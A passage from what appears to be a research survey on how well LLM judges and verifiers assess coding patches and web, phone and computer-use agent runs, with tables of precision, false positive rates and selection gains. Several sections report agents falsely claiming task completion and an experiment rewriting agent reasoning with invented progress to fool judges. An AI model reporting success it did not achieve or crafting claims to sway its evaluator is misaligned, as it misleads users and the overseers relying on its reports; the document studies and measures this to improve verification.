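| Method | Tasks solved, Qwen3-32B | Tasks solved, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Claude writes tests and runs them on every patch | 33.6% | 49.0% |
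| Claude writes its own patch, and a judge scores similarity to it | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 reads the issue and patch, with no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Running tests that Claude had written was less effective than asking GPT-5 to read the patch. Ficek and colleagues found the opposite on short programs, where LLM-written tests beat reward models. A test for a real project is harder to write because it has to run in the project's environment and distinguish good patches from bad ones. The rubrics were also cheaper, at about $0.29 per task for all 16 patches, compared with $0.52 for the tests.

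The rubrics worked better when Claude explored the project before writing them. When it wrote them from the issue alone, the share of tasks solved by the selected patches fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. The second difference is smaller than the margin of about 2.2 points that Raghavendra and colleagues give for the rubric result. The rubric's lead over the single call is more convincing because it appeared with both agents.

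Selection results don't measure how many broken patches the judge would accept when scoring them one at a time. The rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's patches. Most passing patches scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. The false positive rate would depend on the score required to accept a patch. A high threshold would reject good work, because even the developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude's rubrics. One recurring cause of low scores for good fixes was that the rubrics were too specific about where the edits should go.

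Some low scores may point to gaps in the tests. For patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It rated the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. These ratings are an LLM's opinion, so a developer would need to run new tests to confirm which objections were right.

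### Security patches and the 80% agreement

PatchEval contains 1,000 known security flaws in software written in Go, JavaScript and Python. For 230 of them, Wei and colleagues provide an environment where a patch has to block a sample attack and pass the project's ordinary tests. They also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 judge whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. The patches came from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

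The judges agreed with the test results on 76–81% of patches. Wei and colleagues regard running the tests as the standard but conclude that an LLM judge can be a practical substitute when an approximate answer is enough.

That conclusion looks doubtful because so few patches worked. Only 43 to 52 of each model's 230 patches passed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch without reading it would agree with the tests 77–81% of the time. None of the six pairings of judge and patch-writing model beat this baseline by more than one patch.

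It is possible to estimate the judges' error rates from the published counts, assuming that a patch had to pass both kinds of test. For example, Gemini 2.5 accepted 45 of DeepSeek-R1's patches, 44 patches passed, and the judge disagreed with the tests on about 47. Adding the accepted patches to the passing ones counts each correct acceptance twice and each disagreement once, so

correct acceptances = (45 + 44 − 47) / 2 = 21.

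The judge accepted 24 broken patches and rejected 23 working ones. Its false positive rate was about 13%, and its precision was 47%. Across the six pairings, the false positive rate ranged from about 9% to 15% and precision from 40% to 51%. The judges rejected between 52% and 73% of the working patches.

These judges were strict. In the guessing model, they guessed "correct" only 11–21% of the time when unsure, but they properly evaluated at most about a third of the patches. Comparing patches with the reference solution may have made them stricter. Wei and colleagues report that the judges sometimes rejected a working patch because it was written differently from the developers' fix.

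The judges also missed faults that any attempt to run the code would expose. One patch for the monitoring tool Grafana built its database connection more safely, and the judge approved it for that reason. But the patch used a package without importing it, so the program didn't compile.

The two judges also often disagreed with each other. Of the patches GPT-4.1 wrote for all 1,000 flaws, GPT-4.1 itself accepted 160 and Gemini 2.5 accepted 254. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but to be useful they would need to beat rejecting every patch by a clear margin.

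### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Selection results need baselines too, namely random and perfect selection from the same candidates. The headroom calculation combines them into one figure:

share captured = (judge's picks − average candidate) / (perfect picks − average candidate).

Kwok and colleagues report all the numbers needed. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads two trajectories and scores each from 1 to 20. They average all 20 scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, whereas an ordinary judge would report only the most probable score. If the model puts 60% on 18 and 40% on 15, the result is 16.8 instead of 18. They repeat this eight times for each of three criteria, average the results, and run a tournament among the candidates.

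The averaging removes ties, which made up 27% of an ordinary judge's comparisons on Terminal-Bench, but it doesn't always break them correctly. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini judge one pair of runs 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, Gemini scored the correct run higher 12 times and gave both runs the same score 88 times. With averaged scores on the 20-point scale, it scored the correct run higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times.

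On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three runs for each task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The candidates solved 76.1% of tasks on average, the judge's picks solved 78.2%, and perfect selection would have solved 84.4%. The share captured is

(78.2 − 76.1) / (84.4 − 76.1) = 2.1 / 8.3 ≈ 0.25.

The judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Its picks solved 391 of the 500 tasks, while perfect picks would have solved 422. On 31 tasks, it chose a broken patch when a working one was available.

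Always using the patch from Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three models, would solve 384 tasks (76.8%), so the judge added only seven. Measured from this baseline, the judge gained 1.4 of a possible 7.6 percentage points, or 18%.

The same calculation gives higher shares in some other experiments.

| Judge and candidates | Average | Judge's picks | Perfect picks | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
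| Rubric, 16 patches from Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Rubric, 16 patches from Qwen3-Coder | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, 5 runs from GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, 3 runs from different models on SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The candidates in the table differ in number and quality, so it doesn't prove that rubrics are the better method. Weaker agents may make more obvious mistakes, which any judge would spot more easily. A fair comparison needs the same candidates. With Qwen3-Coder's 16 patches, for instance, the rubric captured 56% of the possible gain, GPT-5 without a rubric captured 41%, and Claude's tests captured 36%.

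## Judges of web and computer-use agents checked by outcomes

Computer-use agents work in a web browser, on a desktop or on a phone. Their results, such as a booking, an edited spreadsheet or a message in a staff channel, are harder to check than a code patch, which comes with tests to run. The agents read the screen from screenshots or from the accessibility tree (a text outline of the buttons, fields and labels on the page), and a run can take a hundred steps. A judge has to work out from the record of the run whether the user got what they asked for.

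Researchers check judges of web and computer-use agents against one of two kinds of label. The first comes from a program that runs when the agent stops and compares a database record, a file or the final web address with what the task requires. OSWorld (desktop tasks), AndroidWorld (phone tasks) and WebArena (tasks on self-hosted websites) supply such a program for every task. Like hidden tests, these programs cover only what their developers thought to check. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates three reasons for a recorded failure: the agent failed, the program rejected a good result, or the task was impossible.

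The second kind of label comes from people who watch the whole run and decide whether it succeeded. This works on live websites, where researchers can't read the database, and on tasks with many acceptable results. These labels are still opinions, but only about whether the run succeeded, which people can usually tell from the screenshots.

### AgentRewardBench and WebJudge

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. When two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent succeeded.

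None of the 12 LLM judges reached a precision of 70%. The best, GPT-4o reading the final accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. It made one of its mistakes on a task where the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

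Low precision partly reflects how often these agents failed. In a subset of 292 runs that *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reused, 32% succeeded. If that share holds for the full set, GPT-4o accepted about 17% of the failed runs. That is much less lenient than its 70% precision suggests, but it still meant that three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed.

The benchmarks' own programs made the opposite error. Measured against the experts' judgments, they had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park failed because the program accepted only the park's name.

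Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tried to make LLM judging more careful with WebJudge, a method with three steps. A model lists the task's key requirements, then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and finally gives a verdict based on the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, because Xue and colleagues found that agents often claimed things that had not happened. They blame such claims for many false positives from the judge of WebVoyager, a popular web benchmark. That judge reads the final answer and the screenshots but not the actions.

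Xue and colleagues also used human labels. Six agents attempted 300 tasks on live websites, and at least two people marked each run. When both judges used the model o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

On the AgentRewardBench runs, WebJudge had a precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini, which almost matched the official programs. But with o4-mini it was also about as strict as those programs, giving similar success rates on WebArena.

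| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official programs | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% | 14.5% |

WebJudge accepted 33.3% of Claude's runs, although 55.1% had succeeded, so it accepted at most about 60% of the successful ones. It ranked the four agents in the same order as the experts did, unlike the GPT-4o judge and the official programs, but it put Claude one point ahead of GPT-4o instead of 13.

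Newer judges have mostly stayed on the strict side. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, published in November 2026, the general-purpose LLM judges had a precision of 77–89% on the 292 runs but accepted only 35–65% of the successful ones. They saw no screenshots and only shortened versions of the agent's reasoning and the final page, which may explain why they rejected some successful runs. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, accepted 88.0% of the successful runs, with a precision of 65.3%.

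### The Universal Verifier

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce false positives without rejecting so much good work. Their Universal Verifier makes many separate calls to a model (GPT-5.2 in the main tests).

1. **Write a rubric.** The model sees only the task and writes separate criteria, each worth some points. When it wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. Some criteria are conditional. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are unavailable, the second criterion counts only when the shop has no organic ones.
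2. **Choose the evidence.** The model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and keeps the few most relevant for each. A screenshot from the middle of a long run can therefore still count.
3. **Score the rubric twice.** The first scoring uses only the record of actions, and the second adds the screenshots. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
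4. **Look for side effects.** A separate pass searches for actions that the user didn't request, such as adding a warranty to an order. A rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong.
5. **Report process and outcome separately.** The process score is the share of points earned. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can get full marks for process while failing on outcome.

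Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by an outside company, Browserbase, labelled another 106. The table gives each judge's errors in judging outcome.

| Judge | False positive rate, in-house set | Good runs rejected, in-house set | False positive rate, Browserbase set | Good runs rejected, Browserbase set |
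|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Giving the older judges a stronger model made them much less lenient, but they also rejected more good runs. Youden's J, which accounts for both kinds of error, measures how well a judge tells good runs from bad. The stronger model improved WebVoyager's judge, raising J from 0.31 to 0.46 on the in-house set and from 0.28 to 0.54 on the Browserbase set. It only made WebJudge stricter, and J fell from 0.45 to 0.36 and from 0.48 to 0.45 on the same sets. The Universal Verifier's J was 0.67 on the in-house set and 0.61 on the Browserbase set.

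Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design, not the model. The in-house results strongly support this, but they used those runs while developing the verifier, so 8% is a better guide than 1% to its false positive rate on new work. On the Browserbase set, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 performs fairly close to the verifier. The published rates imply that only about 17 of those 106 runs succeeded, so judging one of them differently changes the share of successful runs rejected by six points. The Browserbase annotators could also see the verifier's unscored rubric while labeling, which may have biased their labels towards its verdicts.

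In a second round, the annotators read the verifier's reasons and changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues say the verifier had found failures the annotators had missed. That is plausible for long runs, but people's agreement with a judge is no longer an independent check once they have read its reasons.

Expert labels also depend on the definition of success. Rosset and colleagues applied their own rules to 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, and counted eight as failures.

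On WebVoyager benchmark runs without human labels, the official judge passed 74.6% of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, and the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. For an agent running GPT-5, the figures were 90.6% and 71.0%. If the verifier rejects about 31% of good runs, Fara-7B's true success rate is somewhere between its two figures. But at that error rate, the verifier would pass only about 69% of the GPT-5 agent's runs even if all of them succeeded, so it probably rejects a smaller share of good runs when the agent is stronger.

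### VeriCUA and the right to abstain

The Universal Verifier has access only to the recording. If an agent edits a document but never saves it, the last screenshot can still look correct. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can also inspect the machine after the agent has stopped. It can take new screenshots, read files, query databases and look up settings, but it can't change anything.

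VeriCUA first identifies which applications are installed and where they store their data. It then lists requirements and chooses checks for each one. Every finding must cite a check that the system ran, and the software discards any citation that doesn't match one.

VeriCUA's rules for combining findings distinguish attested evidence from asserted evidence. A file read or a screenshot taken after an action is attested. The agent's message that it has finished is asserted, as is a screenshot taken before an action that shows what the agent was about to do. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it cannot show that a requirement is met. VeriCUA marks a requirement unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. It judges the run a success if every mandatory requirement is met and a failure if any is unmet. Otherwise, it abstains.

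In one AndroidWorld task, the user wanted a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and then reported that it was done. Two simpler judges accepted the run. VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store and finding three new files.

In the live tests, each benchmark's official program provided the ground truth. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with an LLM judge that saw the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a checking script that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. ScienceBoard is a benchmark of tasks in scientific software.

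| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, final-screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False positive rate, generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| False positive rate, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Good runs that VeriCUA accepts | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Runs that VeriCUA leaves undecided | 18% | 22% | 30% |

In every environment, VeriCUA's false positive rate was at most about half that of either competitor. The AndroidWorld rate is based on only three false positives among about 40 failed runs, so the larger OSWorld and ScienceBoard tests are stronger evidence. A judge that sees one screenshot and answers in one word is also a weak baseline.

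The drawback of leaving runs undecided appears in the last two rows, because the table counts those runs as rejected. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA accepted 24 of the 40 successful runs. The published rates imply that it left about 13 of the other 16 undecided and wrongly rejected about three. On OSWorld, it left undecided about 42 of the 46 successful runs that it didn't accept. A developer could have a person check the undecided runs, whereas a judge that always answers doesn't show which of its rejections are doubtful. But counting undecided runs as failures would understate the agent's success rate. VeriCUA accepted 39% of all OSWorld runs, while the official program passed 44%.

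Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld to the official program wrongly marking a success as a failure. Without those runs, VeriCUA's false positive rate would fall from 13.9% to about 5.5%. The other two judges may have accepted some of the same runs, so their rates could fall too.

Access to files and databases mainly helped VeriCUA decide more runs. When it could use only the screen on AndroidWorld, it decided 45% of runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful ones. With files and databases as well, it decided 82% and accepted 87.9%. It made three false positives in each case, so the evidence rules, rather than the extra access, seem to keep false positives low.

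VeriCUA is less impressive when it has only a recording of the run. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the VeriCUA paper, Qiushi Sun, contains 1,019 recorded runs from the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best of the 27 judges tested, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. VeriCUA's balanced accuracy on these recordings was 86.3%, slightly below the 88.2% of a single call to the same Gemini model. On a difficult subset of 284 runs, VeriCUA did better than the single call, at 68.3% compared with 65.2%. It used about 350,000 tokens per run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

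### Whether access to the environment helps

VeriCUA differs from its competitors in many ways at once. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a judge's access to tools by testing the same model with and without them. It has 516 runs on web searches, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the benchmark rebuilds the final state by replaying the agent's actions, and the judge can then explore it.

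Checking programs produced the labels for those tasks, and people then reviewed the labels by hand. For most of the search tasks, people wrote a rubric and marked the answers. The exception is 27 search runs whose labels come from a majority vote among six LLMs and so aren't objective.

Shi and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (P) and the true positive rate (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

| Tasks | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
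|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Average, including searches | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

With tools, both models gained about 13 F1 points on average, mostly on office tasks. But a lenient judge can get a high F1 score. If half the runs succeed, a judge that accepts everything scores 66.7, which is more than either model averaged without tools. GPT-5-mini scored only 45.1 on presentations. If half of those runs succeeded, it must have rejected most of the good ones, unless it did worse than guessing. Access to the document probably helped it confirm good work as well as catch bad work, much as file access did for VeriCUA.

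A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, ahead of GPT-5-mini with them. More rounds of interaction improved DeepSeek's scores, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini averaged 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

Tools are less dependable when they only provide another way to read the same record. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, then swapped the instructions to create failures, a method similar to planting faults. In one recording, the person draws a pentagon in a logo that should contain a triangle, then does everything else correctly. Human reviewers checked that each swapped recording failed its new instruction.

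Lù and colleagues gave each judge either the whole recording at once or tools for searching through it. On the 528 hardest items, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 68.6% with the whole recording and 80.9% with tools, the best result in the paper. Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4% with tools, perhaps because choosing where to look was harder for the smaller model than reading everything. With the whole recording, Qwen accepted 93.8% of the good runs but rejected only 61.5% of the bad ones. The software that supplied the tools also changed how the judge managed its context and selected screenshots, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. Unlike the AJ-Bench judges, these judges could use only the evidence in the recording.

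### How judge errors reorder agents

In AgentRewardBench, the GPT-4o judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena because it overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by only 8. If a judge's error rates were the same for every agent, it would shrink the gaps between their measured success rates but, given enough runs, still rank them correctly.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges of phone agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, has 931 runs by four agents on tasks from six existing benchmarks. For the ground truth, two to four people labelled each run and discussed any disagreements. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models, and the 30 judges were right 76.4% to 90.9% of the time.

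They then ranked the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once using the human labels and once using each judge. The judges' errors moved some combinations by up to 13 places. A typical combination has only about 39 runs, so a few wrong verdicts can change its rank a lot. The ranking also mixes easy benchmarks with hard ones, so it differs somewhat from a leaderboard on which every agent attempts the same tasks.

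A judge's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how faithfully it ranked the agents, compared with 0.87 for balanced accuracy and 0.00 for precision. A judge can achieve high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes, but the number of those is weak evidence of how many less obvious ones each agent had. Precision is therefore a poor basis for choosing a leaderboard's judge, though AgentRewardBench used it as its main measure.

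Wang and colleagues also found less benefit from elaborate design than Rosset and colleagues did. Their simplest judge, which reads the task, the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots, had the highest accuracy with three of the five models and was never significantly worse than a more complex method. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower than this simple judge while using 20 times as many tokens. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the comparison didn't include the Universal Verifier and web pages may hide more of the decisive evidence than phone screens do.

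The choice of model also affected whether judges tended to reject good runs or accept bad ones. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such runs were good ones that the judge rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were bad ones that the judge accepted, often because it overlooked a condition in the task or settled for partial completion.

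Finally, they trained a small phone agent by reinforcement learning on AndroidWorld, using four different sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Precision | Agent's best success rate on the easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's official program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| Simple judge with GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| Simple judge with GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
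| Simple judge with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

The official program also measured the final success rates, which favours the agent trained on it. Comparing the three LLM judges is fairer, and the most accurate of them produced the best agent. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer bad runs and its agent did slightly better. Wang and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when training ended.

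## Why judges accept plausible but wrong work

An LLM judge may accept wrong work because it relies on a confident claim, lacks the evidence that would expose the mistake, can't solve the task itself, or is misled by work that looks right. These causes often occur together. For example, a judge that can't inspect a database has to rely mostly on the agent's claims about it. The most useful experiments therefore change only one factor at a time.

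### Confident claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies runs in which an agent reports success although the environment shows that the task failed, and calls this false success. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database contains no refund.

The larger of Advani's two datasets has 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-Bench, by eight models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Based on the final state of the environment, 1,730 runs had failed. Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases that claim completion (false successes) or admit failure (honest failures), and found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures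 and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

Five judges then estimated whether the agent had completed the task in each of 295 sampled runs. The table gives their AUC for distinguishing the roughly 105 real successes from the roughly 95 false ones.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
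| The run without its closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| The whole run and a five-point checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| The whole run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| The whole run and the full task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

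No judge reached 0.65 under any condition, and many did no better than guessing. Advani blames confident closing messages. GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama scored runs with assertive closings 0.27 to 0.36 higher on completion than runs whose closings admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. But these runs differ in more than their wording. An agent that admits failure has often handed the customer over to a person, which is good evidence that the task is unfinished.

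Two of Advani's other results suggest that the closing message is only part of the explanation. Removing the message raised the AUC by just 0.03 on average. He also had GPT-4o rewrite only the closings of honest failures so that they claimed success. GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict in only 11 of 45 cases.

The labels may also make some of the judges' errors look worse than they were. A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message says that something is done, even if the agent cancelled a booking against the airline's rules and truthfully reported the cancellation. A judge given the basic prompt couldn't recognise that failure, because the prompt contains the conversation and the tool results but not the rules. The full task specification lists the expected actions and should have exposed such cases, but it raised Sonnet's AUC only from 0.576 to 0.632, so missing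 information can't be the whole explanation either.

### What the AppWorld result can show

Advani's second dataset comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so he could label their claims without interpreting any wording. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs and "fail" in the other 454. On a balanced sample of 200 of these runs, the best of three judges had an AUC of 0.54.

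This figure is much weaker evidence than the τ²-Bench results, because all 200 runs in the sample had failed. A perfect judge of completion would reject them all and score 0.5. The judges also saw only the agent's sequence of calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, and not the data that came back. Sonnet's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are still informative, because they mean it usually rated false successes as more complete than honest failures.

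Advani trained simple classifiers on the same problem, using word counts for τ²-Bench and counts of call names for AppWorld. On tasks outside their training data, they reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.95, respectively. But the classifiers were trained on labelled runs from the same domain, while the judges had no examples. When a classifier trained on airline runs was tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.83.

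He also reports that reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier and about 45% of those used to test the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing a tenth of them can find at most about 22% of the false successes. The AUCs are better evidence that the classifiers did well, because they don't depend on the share of false successes.

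### Changing only the claims

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides stronger evidence that claims cause leniency. The experiment used a model to rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step of 800 web-agent runs, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same. Any change in the verdict therefore came from the rewritten reasoning.

Rewriting an agent's reasoning to describe progress that had not happened raised the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. Making the reasoning sound more competent, without adding claims, raised them by 5 to 10 points. In one run, the agent chose the wrong check-in date for a hotel, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected the run. Gemini accepted the same run after the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a claim that the date was right, although the record of clicks still showed the wrong date.

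False claims raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points when it saw screenshots and by 17.5 points when text captions replaced them, so poor reading of screenshots explains only some of the increase.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini. But strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, also lowered the true positive rate by 10 to 20 points. The warnings seem to have made judges stricter without making them much better at telling real progress from invented progress. Removing honest reasoning also makes judging harder, because judges use it to understand what the agent's clicks were for.

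### Approving requests on unverified claims

In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep verified facts separate from a customer's claims. They wrote 130 requests, such as insurance claims and refunds, that a company's written criteria clearly required the reviewer to deny. Each verified fact sheet showed that exactly one required item was missing. The prompt labelled everything the customer wrote as unverified, so every approval was an error.

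In one case, a kitchen cabinet had fallen on a stand mixer and some plates, and the company had no proof of ownership on file. Claude Haiku 5.5 denied the claim. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, though none was, and Haiku approved the claim because the customer had "now supplied a store receipt". When the same words appeared as a note on a fresh copy of the claim, Haiku denied the claim and pointed out that the note was unverified.

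Yao and colleagues repeated this comparison across the requests without changing the wording of the customer's claim. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly approved.

| Reviewer | Claim is the only note | Claim is a second note in the request | Separate message after the reviewer says "Noted." | Same, plus a line saying the records are unchanged | Reply to a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
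| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 39.2% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 42.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | 19.6% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 3.1% | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 3.0% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.4% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 46.7% | 51.4% | 94.4% | 63.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

The cleanest comparison is between the second note and the separate message after "Noted.", because the reviewer hasn't yet decided in either case. The separate message got more approvals in six of seven combinations of model and reasoning mode, by up to 43 points. A replication found the gap again in four of them. Part of the gap could come from the labels, since one message was labeled a "reply" and the other an "additional note". With identical labels, the gap remained clear in three.

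A later message may look like an update to the records, which would explain why the line saying the records were unchanged removed the significant gap in every combination except Seed with reasoning. But the line also reduced approvals when the claim was the only note (from 19.6% to 1.3% for GPT-5.6-Luna), so it probably worked partly as a general reminder to rely on the records.

Claims of fact affected the judges' approvals much more than tone did. In a single message, emotional appeals, insults and arguments without new facts raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 points. With reasoning off, an invented fact raised them by 5.7 to 22.1 points.

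When customers replied to a denial, an instruction saying that everything the customer writes is unverified cut approvals to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families. The instruction failed in other conditions, such as when the reviewer had earlier promised to consider more information. In that case, DeepSeek without reasoning still approved 45.3% of requests. The instruction also reduced the share of deserving requests that Haiku without reasoning approved, from 86.2% to 76.7%.

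Yao and colleagues didn't test judges of agent runs. Researchers could run the same test on those judges by moving the agent's closing message, since it is also an unverified claim that comes after the rest of the record.

### Evidence the judge never sees

A judge that sees only the message "Fixed the crash" has to guess whether the shop page works, so the more often it guesses "correct", the more wrong work it accepts.

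*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested the separate effects of evidence and instructions on a judge, using 166 answers that models had written from source documents. The experiment varied whether the judge saw the question, the source, and a structured list of requirements. The share of errors found rose by 32 percentage points, entirely because of access to the source. The list of requirements reduced false alarms the most. Better instructions can therefore make a judge more selective about what it reports, but they can't give it the facts it needs to check an answer.

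Giving a judge more text can help it find more errors but also cause more false alarms. The judge found 90.8% of the errors when given only the relevant sentences from the source, and 92.7% when given the whole source. Adding a map of the evidence, written out as text, increased this to 97.9% but led to 5.5 times as many false alarms as the source alone.

### Judging without being able to solve the task

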